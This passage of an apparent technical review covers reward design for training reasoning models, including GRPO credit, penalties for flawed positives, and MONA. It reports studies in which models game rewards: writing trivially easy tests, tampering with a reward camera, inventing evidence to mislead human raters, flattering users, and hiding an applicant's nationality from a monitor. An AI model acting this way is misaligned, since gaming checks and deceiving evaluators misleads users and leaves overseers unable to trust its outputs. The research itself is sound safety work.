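GRPO also limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. With typical settings, raising the probability by more than 28% or lowering it by more than 20% doesn't improve the training objective any further in that round.

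Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. In Karpathy's example of three successes in a hundred attempts, the division raises the credit for each success from +0.97 to +5.69, while each failure gets −0.18. A success that reached the correct answer by invalid steps gets the same +5.69.

Suppose a group contains two sound rollouts with correct answers, one flawed positive and one rollout with a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the flawed positive gets $(1 - 0.5)/0.87 = +0.58$, the same as each sound rollout. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the developer subtracts 1 from the flawed positive's reward.

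| Rollout | Reward for the answer | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound steps | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Correct answer, sound steps | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Flawed positive | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1.73 | −1 | −1.51 |

With the penalty, training discourages the flawed positive, though much less than the wrong answer.

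### Credit for shared openings

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but different steps can still receive different amounts of credit. When several rollouts begin with the same words, their advantages are added together for those words. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that the total is the same as if GRPO had scored the shared opening by the average reward of the rollouts that begin with it. Their proof covers a common version of GRPO that makes one update per batch of rollouts.

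This implicit step reward measures how often a step leads to a correct answer, whether or not the step is valid. Suppose three of four rollouts on the face-mask problem open with the false statement "there are 2 days in a day", and two of those three still reach the correct answer, 12. The fourth opens soundly but gets the wrong answer because of an arithmetic slip. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, the mean is 0 for the group and one third for the rollouts with the false opening, so training makes that opening more likely. Continuation labels have the same weakness.

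Shared openings are common. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using groups of six rollouts, at least two rollouts shared an opening in 99.8% of the groups. The overlap grew during training as the model's solutions became more alike. But openings count as shared only if their words match exactly, so two rollouts that make the same mistake in different words don't pool their credit within a group.

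Sullivan and Koller also found that GRPO can make the opening of an excellent solution less likely. This happens when the same opening also leads to several bad solutions that pull its average score below the group's. The effect is multiplied by the number of rollouts that share the opening. Dividing each token's contribution by that number corrects for this, and the modified method beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons. The correction changes how much weight a shared opening gets, but the opening's score still depends only on final answers.

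### Penalising flawed positives

The penalty in the worked example comes from *FAPO* (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization), by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They first measured how common flawed positives are. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B solve competition-style problems, then used Qwen3-32B to check the solutions with correct answers for invalid steps. It flagged between 20% and 40% of those solutions.

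They next trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based only on its final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. When they instead gave these flawed rollouts the same reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually did better on AIME 2024.

The slow start suggests that flawed positives can be useful early on. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on questions a model rarely answered correctly. On such questions, a half-right attempt may be the best available. They therefore wanted a reward that encourages flawed positives at first and discourages them later.

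Subtracting 1 from a flawed positive's reward does this without a schedule. A sound correct rollout gets a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. When sound correct rollouts outnumber wrong ones, the group's mean is above 0, so the flawed positive's advantage is negative. In a group of three wrong rollouts and one flawed positive, the mean is −0.75 and the flawed positive's advantage is +1.73. Its advantage would be the same without the penalty, because when a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them.

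The penalty also helps when every answer in a group is right, a case where ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. If three of four rollouts are sound and one is flawed, the penalty gives each sound rollout an advantage of +0.58 and the flawed one −1.73.

A 32-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 51.0 to 54.8. The researchers tried several penalty sizes on a 7-billion-parameter model.

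| Reward for a flawed positive | Score of the 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 32.1 |
| 1/3 | 34.6 |
| 0 (the default) | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | 39.6 |

The largest penalty worked best, so the default may be too lenient for this model. (The paper lists 1/3 and −1/3 as sizes of the penalty, but its own formula makes them the rewards that remain.)

The evidence about the steps is weaker than the evidence about accuracy. When Qwen3-32B graded the steps, the penalty cut the share of the larger model's correct answers with flawed reasoning from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. But Qwen3-32B had also labelled the training data for the small checker that applied the penalty. A model trained to satisfy that checker might score well partly because the checker and Qwen3-32B miss the same errors. The researchers also read 60 correct solutions from each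 model, 20 on each of three benchmarks. They found flaws in 15 without the penalty and 9 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of those flaws were on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Qwen3-32B's estimate fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. Multiple-choice answers are much easier to guess, and the training questions were all mathematics.

### What the judge counts as a flaw

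Any estimate of how common flawed positives are depends on the judge. Ding and colleagues tested several models on solutions with correct answers that people had already labelled as sound or flawed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct found 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but about 31% of those it flagged were sound. Weaker judges often objected to trivial things, such as an unsimplified fraction. If a developer used such a judge for the penalty, the model being trained would lose reward for good reasoning. The checker that the researchers trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct found fewer of the flawed solutions, 91.4%, but only 12.5% of those it flagged were sound.

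The definition of a flawed positive is harder to apply to long reasoning traces because, taken literally, it includes a rollout in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it. Ding and colleagues suggest that answers depending heavily on such corrections could count as a kind of flawed positive. Rollouts became shorter under the penalty, which a developer who wants short, direct solutions might welcome. But noticing mistakes is part of reasoning well, and penalizing every mistake could teach a model not to write its mistakes down.

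The researchers also tried rewarding the share of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest. Accuracy rose, then stalled. Their penalty avoids this incentive because it doesn't depend on the number of steps, although a model could still try to hide a weak step from the checker.

### Whether answer rewards already favour valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, are more optimistic about rewarding answers alone. Their argument begins with a simple assumption, that valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after valid reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after invalid reasoning, and $p$ the share of rollouts whose reasoning is valid. In a large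 group, the average advantages are

$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{invalid: } \frac{-p(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, valid reasoning has a positive average advantage and invalid reasoning a negative one, even though nobody has checked a step.

Suppose 40% of rollouts reason validly, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the others. Then 54% of all rollouts are correct, and a third of the correct ones have invalid reasoning. Every correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.92, whether or not its reasoning is valid, and every incorrect one gets −1.08. Because 70% of the rollouts with invalid reasoning fail, they average −0.48, while those with valid reasoning average +0.72. Training therefore discourages invalid reasoning overall, even though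 it reinforces each invalid rollout that reaches the right answer.

The paper concludes that the share of valid reasoning must keep rising. This claim is slightly stronger than the averages support, because an update based on one rollout also changes the probability of others. The argument still gives good reason to expect answer rewards to improve reasoning in many cases.

The assumption can fail. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2. The model uses $2\pi r$, the formula for the circumference, and gets $4\pi$, which is also the area. Suppose the model always answers this question correctly with the wrong formula, but only 95% of the time with the right one, because it occasionally makes a mistake. Then $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, and training favours the wrong formula. Questions with other radii would correct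 this, since the two formulas agree only when $r = 2$. Varied training questions therefore help to make the assumption true.

Wen and colleagues similarly warn that a model may have picked up false beliefs or biases in pretraining that happen to produce right answers, and that training can then strengthen them. Their theorem covers only the questions used in training and doesn't guarantee that better reasoning will carry over to new ones.

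### Counting only sound solutions

To test their claim, Wen and colleagues had to address an earlier result that seemed to conflict with it. A common measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts gets the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that models trained with RLVR do better than the original models when $K$ is small, but that the original models overtake them when $K$ is large. They took this to mean that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

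Wen and colleagues reply that many of the original model's successes are lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts has plenty of chances to stumble on one. Their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. With $G$ attempts, of which $D$ meet this standard, it is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}.$$

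The fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the $G$ include none of the good ones. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, and three have the right answer, but only one of those three also has sound reasoning. Its Pass@5 is 92%, and its CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on answer rewards. The original model caught up with it on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when measured by Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both when measured by CoT-Pass@K, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems that the original could already solve soundly, and there was none on a set with many physics questions.

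Here too, a model judged the reasoning. This 8-billion-parameter model read each solution several times, and the researchers inspected difficult cases themselves. They acknowledge that the result could also mean the trained model learned to write reasoning in which this judge can't find errors. The judge played no part in the training, so the model wasn't directly rewarded for fooling it, but more polished solutions could still make errors harder for it to find.

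In the later conference version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a test that didn't rely on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate rollouts from different stages of the reinforcement learning. Copies that imitated later rollouts got more AIME problems right on the first attempt. This held even for rollouts the judge had marked as incorrect, which suggests that the errors in later rollouts are often minor or occur within otherwise useful reasoning.

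### Whether the two findings conflict

Ding and colleagues found that the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%, while Wen and colleagues argue that training on answers favours valid reasoning. Both can be true, because that share excludes rollouts with wrong answers. The left column below repeats the earlier example, and the right column shows one way it could develop.

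| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with valid reasoning | 40% | 60% |
| Valid reasoning that reaches the right answer | 90% | 95% |
| Invalid reasoning that reaches the right answer | 30% | 71% |
| All rollouts with the right answer | 54% | 85% |
| Flawed share of right answers | 33% | 33% |

Valid reasoning has become much more common, as Wen and colleagues predict, but a user who sees only correct answers would find just as many flaws in them as before. This is because the remaining invalid reasoning now reaches correct answers far more often, which makes sense if most of the errors that survive training don't make the answer wrong. Wen and colleagues expected invalid reasoning to succeed less often as training went on, but in Ding and colleagues' run it must have succeeded more often if valid reasoning also became more common.

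The two groups disagree about the trend. Wen and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly during their own training run. They used a larger model and a different judge, and either could explain the difference.

They agree more closely about where training ends up. After 400 steps, Wen and colleagues' model almost always answered correctly on most of the training questions they examined. Yet on the median question, only about 70% of those correct answers had sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues accept that answer rewards alone may never remove the remaining errors, since these questions no longer give ordinary GRPO a training signal. The penalty for flawed positives still works at this point.

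### Combining the answer check with step checks

A stricter approach gives a correct answer reached by invalid steps no more reward than a wrong answer, as did the rule that worked well on synthetic arithmetic. Wang and colleagues tested such a reward on science and mathematics questions, using GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, to judge both the answers and the reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same models with GPT-OSS-120B checking only the answers.

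Across seven benchmarks, the strict reward raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 37.12% to 41.70%, and that of Qwen3-14B-Base from 43.15% to 47.07%. The largest gains were on competition mathematics, such as AIME 2024, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 21.04% to 29.64%. But the larger model's score on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.26% to 31.60%.

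The experiment shows that checking the reasoning can improve accuracy, but not that the trained models wrote fewer flawed solutions, because the benchmarks scored only final answers. The checker, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the correct verdict on only 45.92% of a set of responses that human experts had labelled as having right answers but faulty derivations. Even a checker that misses about half of such cases seems to be useful. A better one might help more, since models trained with more accurate checkers generally scored higher in the same study.

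Wang and colleagues trained with PPO, but under GRPO the strict reward would differ from Ding and colleagues' penalty mainly on hard questions. If a group contains three wrong answers and one flawed positive, all four get the same score under the strict reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The penalty still pushes the model towards the flawed positive. The strict reward therefore suits a model that already produces some sound solutions to most of its training questions.

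*VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO if any answer in a group is right, and uses step scores only when every answer is wrong. Groups with no right answer are common on hard questions. If a model has a 5% chance of success, all eight rollouts in a group will be wrong 66% of the time. For these groups, VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps and compares the totals across the group.

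VeriGate never penalises a flawed positive, because a flawed positive has a right answer by definition. It addresses the shortage of feedback on hard questions, not this problem. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.8% accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks when trained with VeriGate, compared with 24.8% with ordinary GRPO. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 43.6% and 42.0%. When step scores replaced the answer check entirely, the smaller model's accuracy on grade-school problems was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% under ordinary GRPO. The step scores rose quickly during this training, but the number of right answers barely changed.

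The main practical difference between these methods is when they use the step checker.

| Method | When the step checker affects training | Effect on a flawed positive |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | Never | Same reward as a sound solution |
| Ding and colleagues' penalty | When the answer is right | Encouraged until sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, then discouraged |
| Strict reward | When the answer is right | Same reward as a wrong answer |
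| VeriGate | When every answer in the group is wrong | Same reward as a sound solution |

The two methods that act on flawed positives need a checker that is good at finding faults in solutions with right answers, and many checkers are weakest at this. Both methods also take more computing power. Ding and colleagues report that their small checker added less than 20% to training time.

### Programs that pass faulty tests

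With code, an answer check can also accept a wrong program. If a test confirms only that a function returns 55 for the tenth Fibonacci number, a program that does so but crashes on the first number will pass. This differs from a flawed positive, in which the answer is correct but the reasoning is invalid.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much this matters in training. Zhang used short Python tasks from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per task. A later project added about a hundred more tests for each task. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests as the reward and another with the added tests, keeping everything else the same. The main models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps.

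The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new tasks, which Zhang scored with the added tests, they did only 0.20 points worse than the others, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. The extra reward was therefore mostly measurement error, and it barely harmed the models' ability over this short period.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. Only 47.57% were wrong. The rest failed because the added tests were faulty, the program ran out of time, or something similar happened. A developer who trusted the added tests would have counted about twice as many wrong programs in this group as there were.

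Faulty tests cause systematic errors. The same wrong program passes the same weak test every time, and GRPO gives it the same advantage as a correct program in its group. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every pass was false, so training reinforced only programs that had failed the added tests. Even so, false passes did not become more common during training. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes, and Zhang found no sign that the models had learned to exploit the tests. Larger models or longer training could give different results.

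This also affects the evidence for RLVR in programming. Wen and colleagues treat Pass@K as reliable for code because running each program makes lucky guesses less likely, which is reasonable when the tests are thorough. A developer can look for weak tests before training by having the untrained model write several programs for each task and running them against a larger set of tests. Zhang did this with 16 programs per task, and the tasks with the most false passes were mostly the same ones that had the most during training.

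## Training on questions that have no answer key

A program can check a sum against an answer key, but there is no key for legal advice, or for most medical advice, research and factual reporting. Developers can instead train models on exam questions that do have a key, or base the reward on the rating that a person or another model gives the finished answer.

### Medical exams

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe in *Gazal-R1* how they trained a medical model with 32 billion parameters, first to imitate more than 100,000 examples of clinical reasoning and then with GRPO on multiple-choice questions. The model answers 87.1% of the medical exam questions in MedQA correctly. They warn that training on multiple-choice questions can let a model reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

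Suppose a question describes a woman with heavy periods, tiredness, small red blood cells and low iron stores, and asks for the best treatment. A model correctly chooses iron tablets, but says that small red cells are a sign of too little vitamin B12, which iron helps the body absorb. Both claims are false, and a lack of B12 typically makes red cells larger. The model still gets full marks because only its answer is checked, but a patient who believed the explanation might start taking B12 and never ask why she was losing iron.

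Some right choices are guesses. If a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will get about 85 right, and it will also write explanations for the roughly five it guessed correctly. An exam score therefore measures how often the model's choices are right, but not how often a doctor can safely use its explanations.

### How ratings reward persuasion

Raters can judge an explanation as well as a choice, but they can reward only what they notice. Suppose a model answers a share $c$ of questions correctly, and raters approve a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

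$$A = ca + (1-c)w.$$

A model can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If it answers 50% of questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its overall approval rate is 60%. Answering 60% of questions correctly raises that to 64%. Making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 70% of them raises it to 75% instead. After that, the same improvement in accuracy adds only one percentage point, so the model has little left to gain from being right more often.

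Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators then saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

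The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
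| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three models. The trained reading models invented more believable evidence, picked out misleading fragments of the passage and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, which led evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading it. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

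A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't identify the right answer. The model in training was given a passage cut so short that, in about 87% of cases, it lacked the information needed to answer the question. In the runs that used the general reward model, the critics switched to a newer model that could read the whole passage, gave the reward model the passage, and had the model in training reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

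The critics didn't repeat the human study, and the evaluators in the original study did have the passage. So the trained models did mislead people more often, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such models. It is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its rater has the information needed to find the right answer, which may be normal in research or legal advice.

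Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied stronger pressure to persuade in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained a small model to play the prosecutor in cases taken from historical trial records of London's Old Bailey. The model had a fixed list of evidence to draw on, and its reward was almost entirely the increase in a juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, it went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. It also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, neither of which it had been trained on.

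When the researchers asked the prosecutor whether its invented claims were true, later versions were worse than earlier ones at spotting the fabrications, so it wasn't simply lying. Logical arguments also tended to go with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrications. Penalising bad tactics, showing the model honest examples and telling it which tactics were acceptable worked best in combination. Teaching it to detect fabrications did not reliably help on its own. The juror was another language model, which also did the auditing, so the exact numbers may not apply to people.

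Flattering the reader is a less obvious form of the same problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. Human ratings can encourage this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. It adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so agreement among them doesn't rule one out. Selecting drafts by score can quickly amplify a slight tendency to flatter. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its drafts and the reward model always scores those drafts highest. Picking the highest-scoring of eight drafts then gives a flattering answer 83% of the time.

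Users don't necessarily learn to discount a bad adviser. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to assistants that differed in how helpful they had been. When nobody told them afterwards which answers were right, all the assistants remained highly persuasive, and repeated conversations didn't change how much people relied on them. People did adjust in a version with feedback. Questions without an answer key rarely come with such feedback, so a developer can't count on users' ratings to correct the problem over time.

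### Checking claims against sources

A developer can instead make the reward depend on evidence outside the answer. The model must cite a source for each factual claim. A checker splits the answer into claims, opens each source, finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the claim. The reward can be the share of claims that pass, or zero if an important one fails.

Suppose a model is writing a report on how to get better ratings from people. It states, "Paying raters a bonus for accuracy raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%," and cites *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a real paper.

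| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes |
| Is it about paying raters for accuracy? | Yes |
| Does it contain both figures? | Yes |
| Does the passage support the claim as written? | No. The figures cover only the examples that an AI model got wrong, and the bonus did not raise accuracy overall. |

A checker that stopped after the third row would reward a false claim. The model could correct the claim by adding "on examples that an AI model got wrong", but should still word it cautiously because the difference only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.049$). The same paper gives some support for showing sources to human raters, since search results and evidence raised their overall accuracy when they had no bonus. The increase was not significant when they had one.

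*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) builds a similar check into training. Its model answers questions by searching Wikipedia and reasoning about what it finds. A large model labelled each step by whether it was logical and whether the retrieved passages supported it, and a smaller checker learned from those labels. The researchers then trained the answering model to prefer steps that the checker approved and that tended to lead to good answers.

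Across five sets of questions, the trained model's answer matched the reference exactly 34.5% of the time, compared with 32.0% for Search-R1, a system trained only on final answers. A fairer comparison is with the same method without the checker, which scored 32.7%, so the gain is small but useful. But all these questions have answer keys, and the training used them, so the experiment doesn't show how well a source check works as the main reward for a long report.

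A source check can pass a false claim if the source makes the same mistake. For example, a model could cite Wen, Zhong and colleagues for the claim that standard training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. Their paper does say this, so the claim would pass unless the checker also looked for criticism of the paper. A model can also leave out evidence. If it cites three trials in which a treatment worked and ignores five in which it didn't, every sentence may be supported and the conclusion still wrong. Models can also misrepresent real evidence they have. The prosecutor in Wei and colleagues' experiment increasingly misrepresented items on its list as well as inventing new ones.

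### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric can ask for what a source check misses, such as contrary evidence. An expert, or a model with an expert's help, writes down what a good answer must contain before seeing any answers. A judge then gives the answer a score $s_c$ on each criterion $c$, and a program combines the scores with fixed weights $w_c$:

$$R = \sum_c w_c s_c.$$

For the question "Should I take iron tablets because I'm tired?", a rubric might give 0.4 for recommending a blood test first, 0.3 for explaining who should avoid iron, 0.2 for describing the evidence fairly and 0.1 for clarity. An answer that does everything except give the warning scores 0.7, even though the omission could harm someone with haemochromatosis, a condition in which the body stores too much iron. The developer can fix this by giving no reward to answers without the warning, but faults that nobody thought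 to list are harder to deal with.

The judge can also decide first and fill in the rubric afterwards. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to compare summaries and explain their choices. They kept the summaries the same but changed the labels identifying each one as the work of a language model or an older program. Sometimes they swapped the labels or added an official-looking but meaningless badge. The judges' explanations shifted to fit the labels. Longer or more confident wording also swayed the judges, even when the summaries were identical.

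Tapwal and colleagues found that a procedure they call Proof-Before-Preference made judges much less sensitive to such cues. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the source document, and can't edit them later. It then scores the summaries using only those notes. Telling the judge to go through the criteria before deciding works less well, because it can still choose evidence to suit a verdict it already favours.

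This test covered only judging. A model in training could still find wording that makes the judge write favourable notes, even if those notes are then locked. Rubric judges, like learned step scorers, are therefore safer for comparing finished answers than for long training runs, unless people keep checking them on new answers.

### Approving steps before their results are known

Grading with sources and rubrics still means judging a finished piece of work. In *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for judging how a system does the work. The essay came from Ought, a research organisation that was building tools for literature reviews. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched a thousand similar telescopes succeed or fail.

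Their example is a review of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies what the person wants to know, searches for studies, and checks whether each one is relevant, is a controlled trial or an analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, it broadens the question and searches again. A person can judge each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements will work.

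Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer this approach. It can be used where results arrive too late to train on, as with policy advice or forecasts for the next thirty years. It also gives the system no measure of success to game. They admit that training a whole system on its results will almost always do better on whatever a developer measures, and that such training has repeatedly beaten more structured designs in vision and language. OpenAI also cautioned that nobody knew how far the results of its own work on step supervision would extend beyond mathematics.

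#### The tampering argument

The second reason matters most when a system can change how people evaluate it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If an early action raises later rewards by damaging a sensor or weakening a test, training makes that action more likely, and the overseer may never notice.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training favours actions that maximise the expected value of

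$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T,$$

the rewards from step $i$ to the end. MONA favours actions that maximise

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be. The overseer looks ahead, but must not wait to see what happens. This rules out continuation labels, which depend on final answers.

One test in the MONA paper shows how the method differs from ordinary training. A program on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The task ends once a camera detects a box going in. If the program blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. Suppose the honest route takes 5 moves, for a total of 0.95, and the tampering route takes 15, for a total of 1.85. Ordinary training then favours tampering. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera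 earns only its own −0.01 and whatever approval the overseer gives it. The extra point comes later and doesn't count towards that move.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published runs with a neural network, ordinary training produced tampering 91.5% of the time and training with MONA never did. The program trained with MONA did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

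#### Tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues also tried MONA on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward was high even though its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

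In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one case, the applicant earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the model described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the model wrote that the applicant had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities this way greatly reduced the model's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change did not affect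 the score of the model trained with MONA.

The monitor may not be why the model hid nationality. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, reports that the researchers once reversed the monitor's score by accident, and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but got almost the same result. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention it.

The rule against using results was essential. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The hidden signals came back because they helped the copy reach the rewarded decision.

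#### What reviewers can understand

MONA doesn't stop a model from misleading the reviewer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, since one flattering answer can earn approval immediately. Ordinary ratings of single chatbot responses already work much like MONA, as the follow-up post points out. So when a model answers a question in one response, step approval adds little protection unless the developer divides the work into parts that a reviewer can judge.

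Even then, the reviewer has to understand each part. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, expects models to write increasingly elaborate explanations of why their next step is a good one. These explanations could become subtly manipulative, and then outright false where reviewers can't check them. Byrnes still thinks this is much less dangerous than training a model to seize resources in the real world, and he agrees that approving each step largely removes the incentive to do that. But the model could still develop long-term aims of its own.

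A more capable reviewer can also reward a trick without the developer learning about it. In the loan task, a developer might ask a prediction market how well each rewritten application would work. The traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and their forecast would then encourage the trick.

#### The cost in performance

A model that can take only steps its reviewer approves of may miss good ideas that the reviewer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Expert players at first thought it was a mistake, and a model trained on their approval would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest MONA for cases where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all, but they don't recommend it for current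 systems.

Byrnes expects judging each step on its own to have severe drawbacks for advanced systems. He imagines an employee who, before sending each email, believes that the world is about to end and that the boss will judge only that email. Such an employee has no reason to care whether the project succeeds. Many good steps also make sense only to someone who knows everything that has happened so far, so reviewing one step fairly could take nearly as long as redoing the project.

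Heath's small follow-up shows how this drawback might appear in practice. He replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with approval from a trained classifier. The best version never tampered with the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, mostly because it hadn't learned the task at all. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might have closed much of the gap, or given the program time to find mistakes in the classifier.

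## Testing whether an answer depends on the written reasoning

A reviewer can approve every step of a solution without learning whether the model's answer depended on any of them. To find out, an experimenter has to change the written reasoning or the question and see what happens to the answer. Some of these tests measure dependence, and others measure faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reports what produced the answer. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) warn that an explanation can seem logical to people without being faithful, and that efforts to make explanations more convincing may make them less faithful.

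### Cutting the trace short

In the simplest test, the model writes a full trace and an answer, and the experimenter then makes it answer again from only the first part of the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this test and a variant that adds a mistake to the trace. The models' answers depended heavily on the trace in some tasks and very little in others.

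If removing written reasoning changes the answer, the removed text made a difference. An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the text to give that answer, but the text may still accurately describe the model's reasons. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers mostly stayed the same with and without a reasoning trace when the model already held a strong belief, whereas unfaithful traces were more common when its belief was weak. Anyone who used unchanged answers to identify unfaithful traces would therefore often pick the wrong ones.

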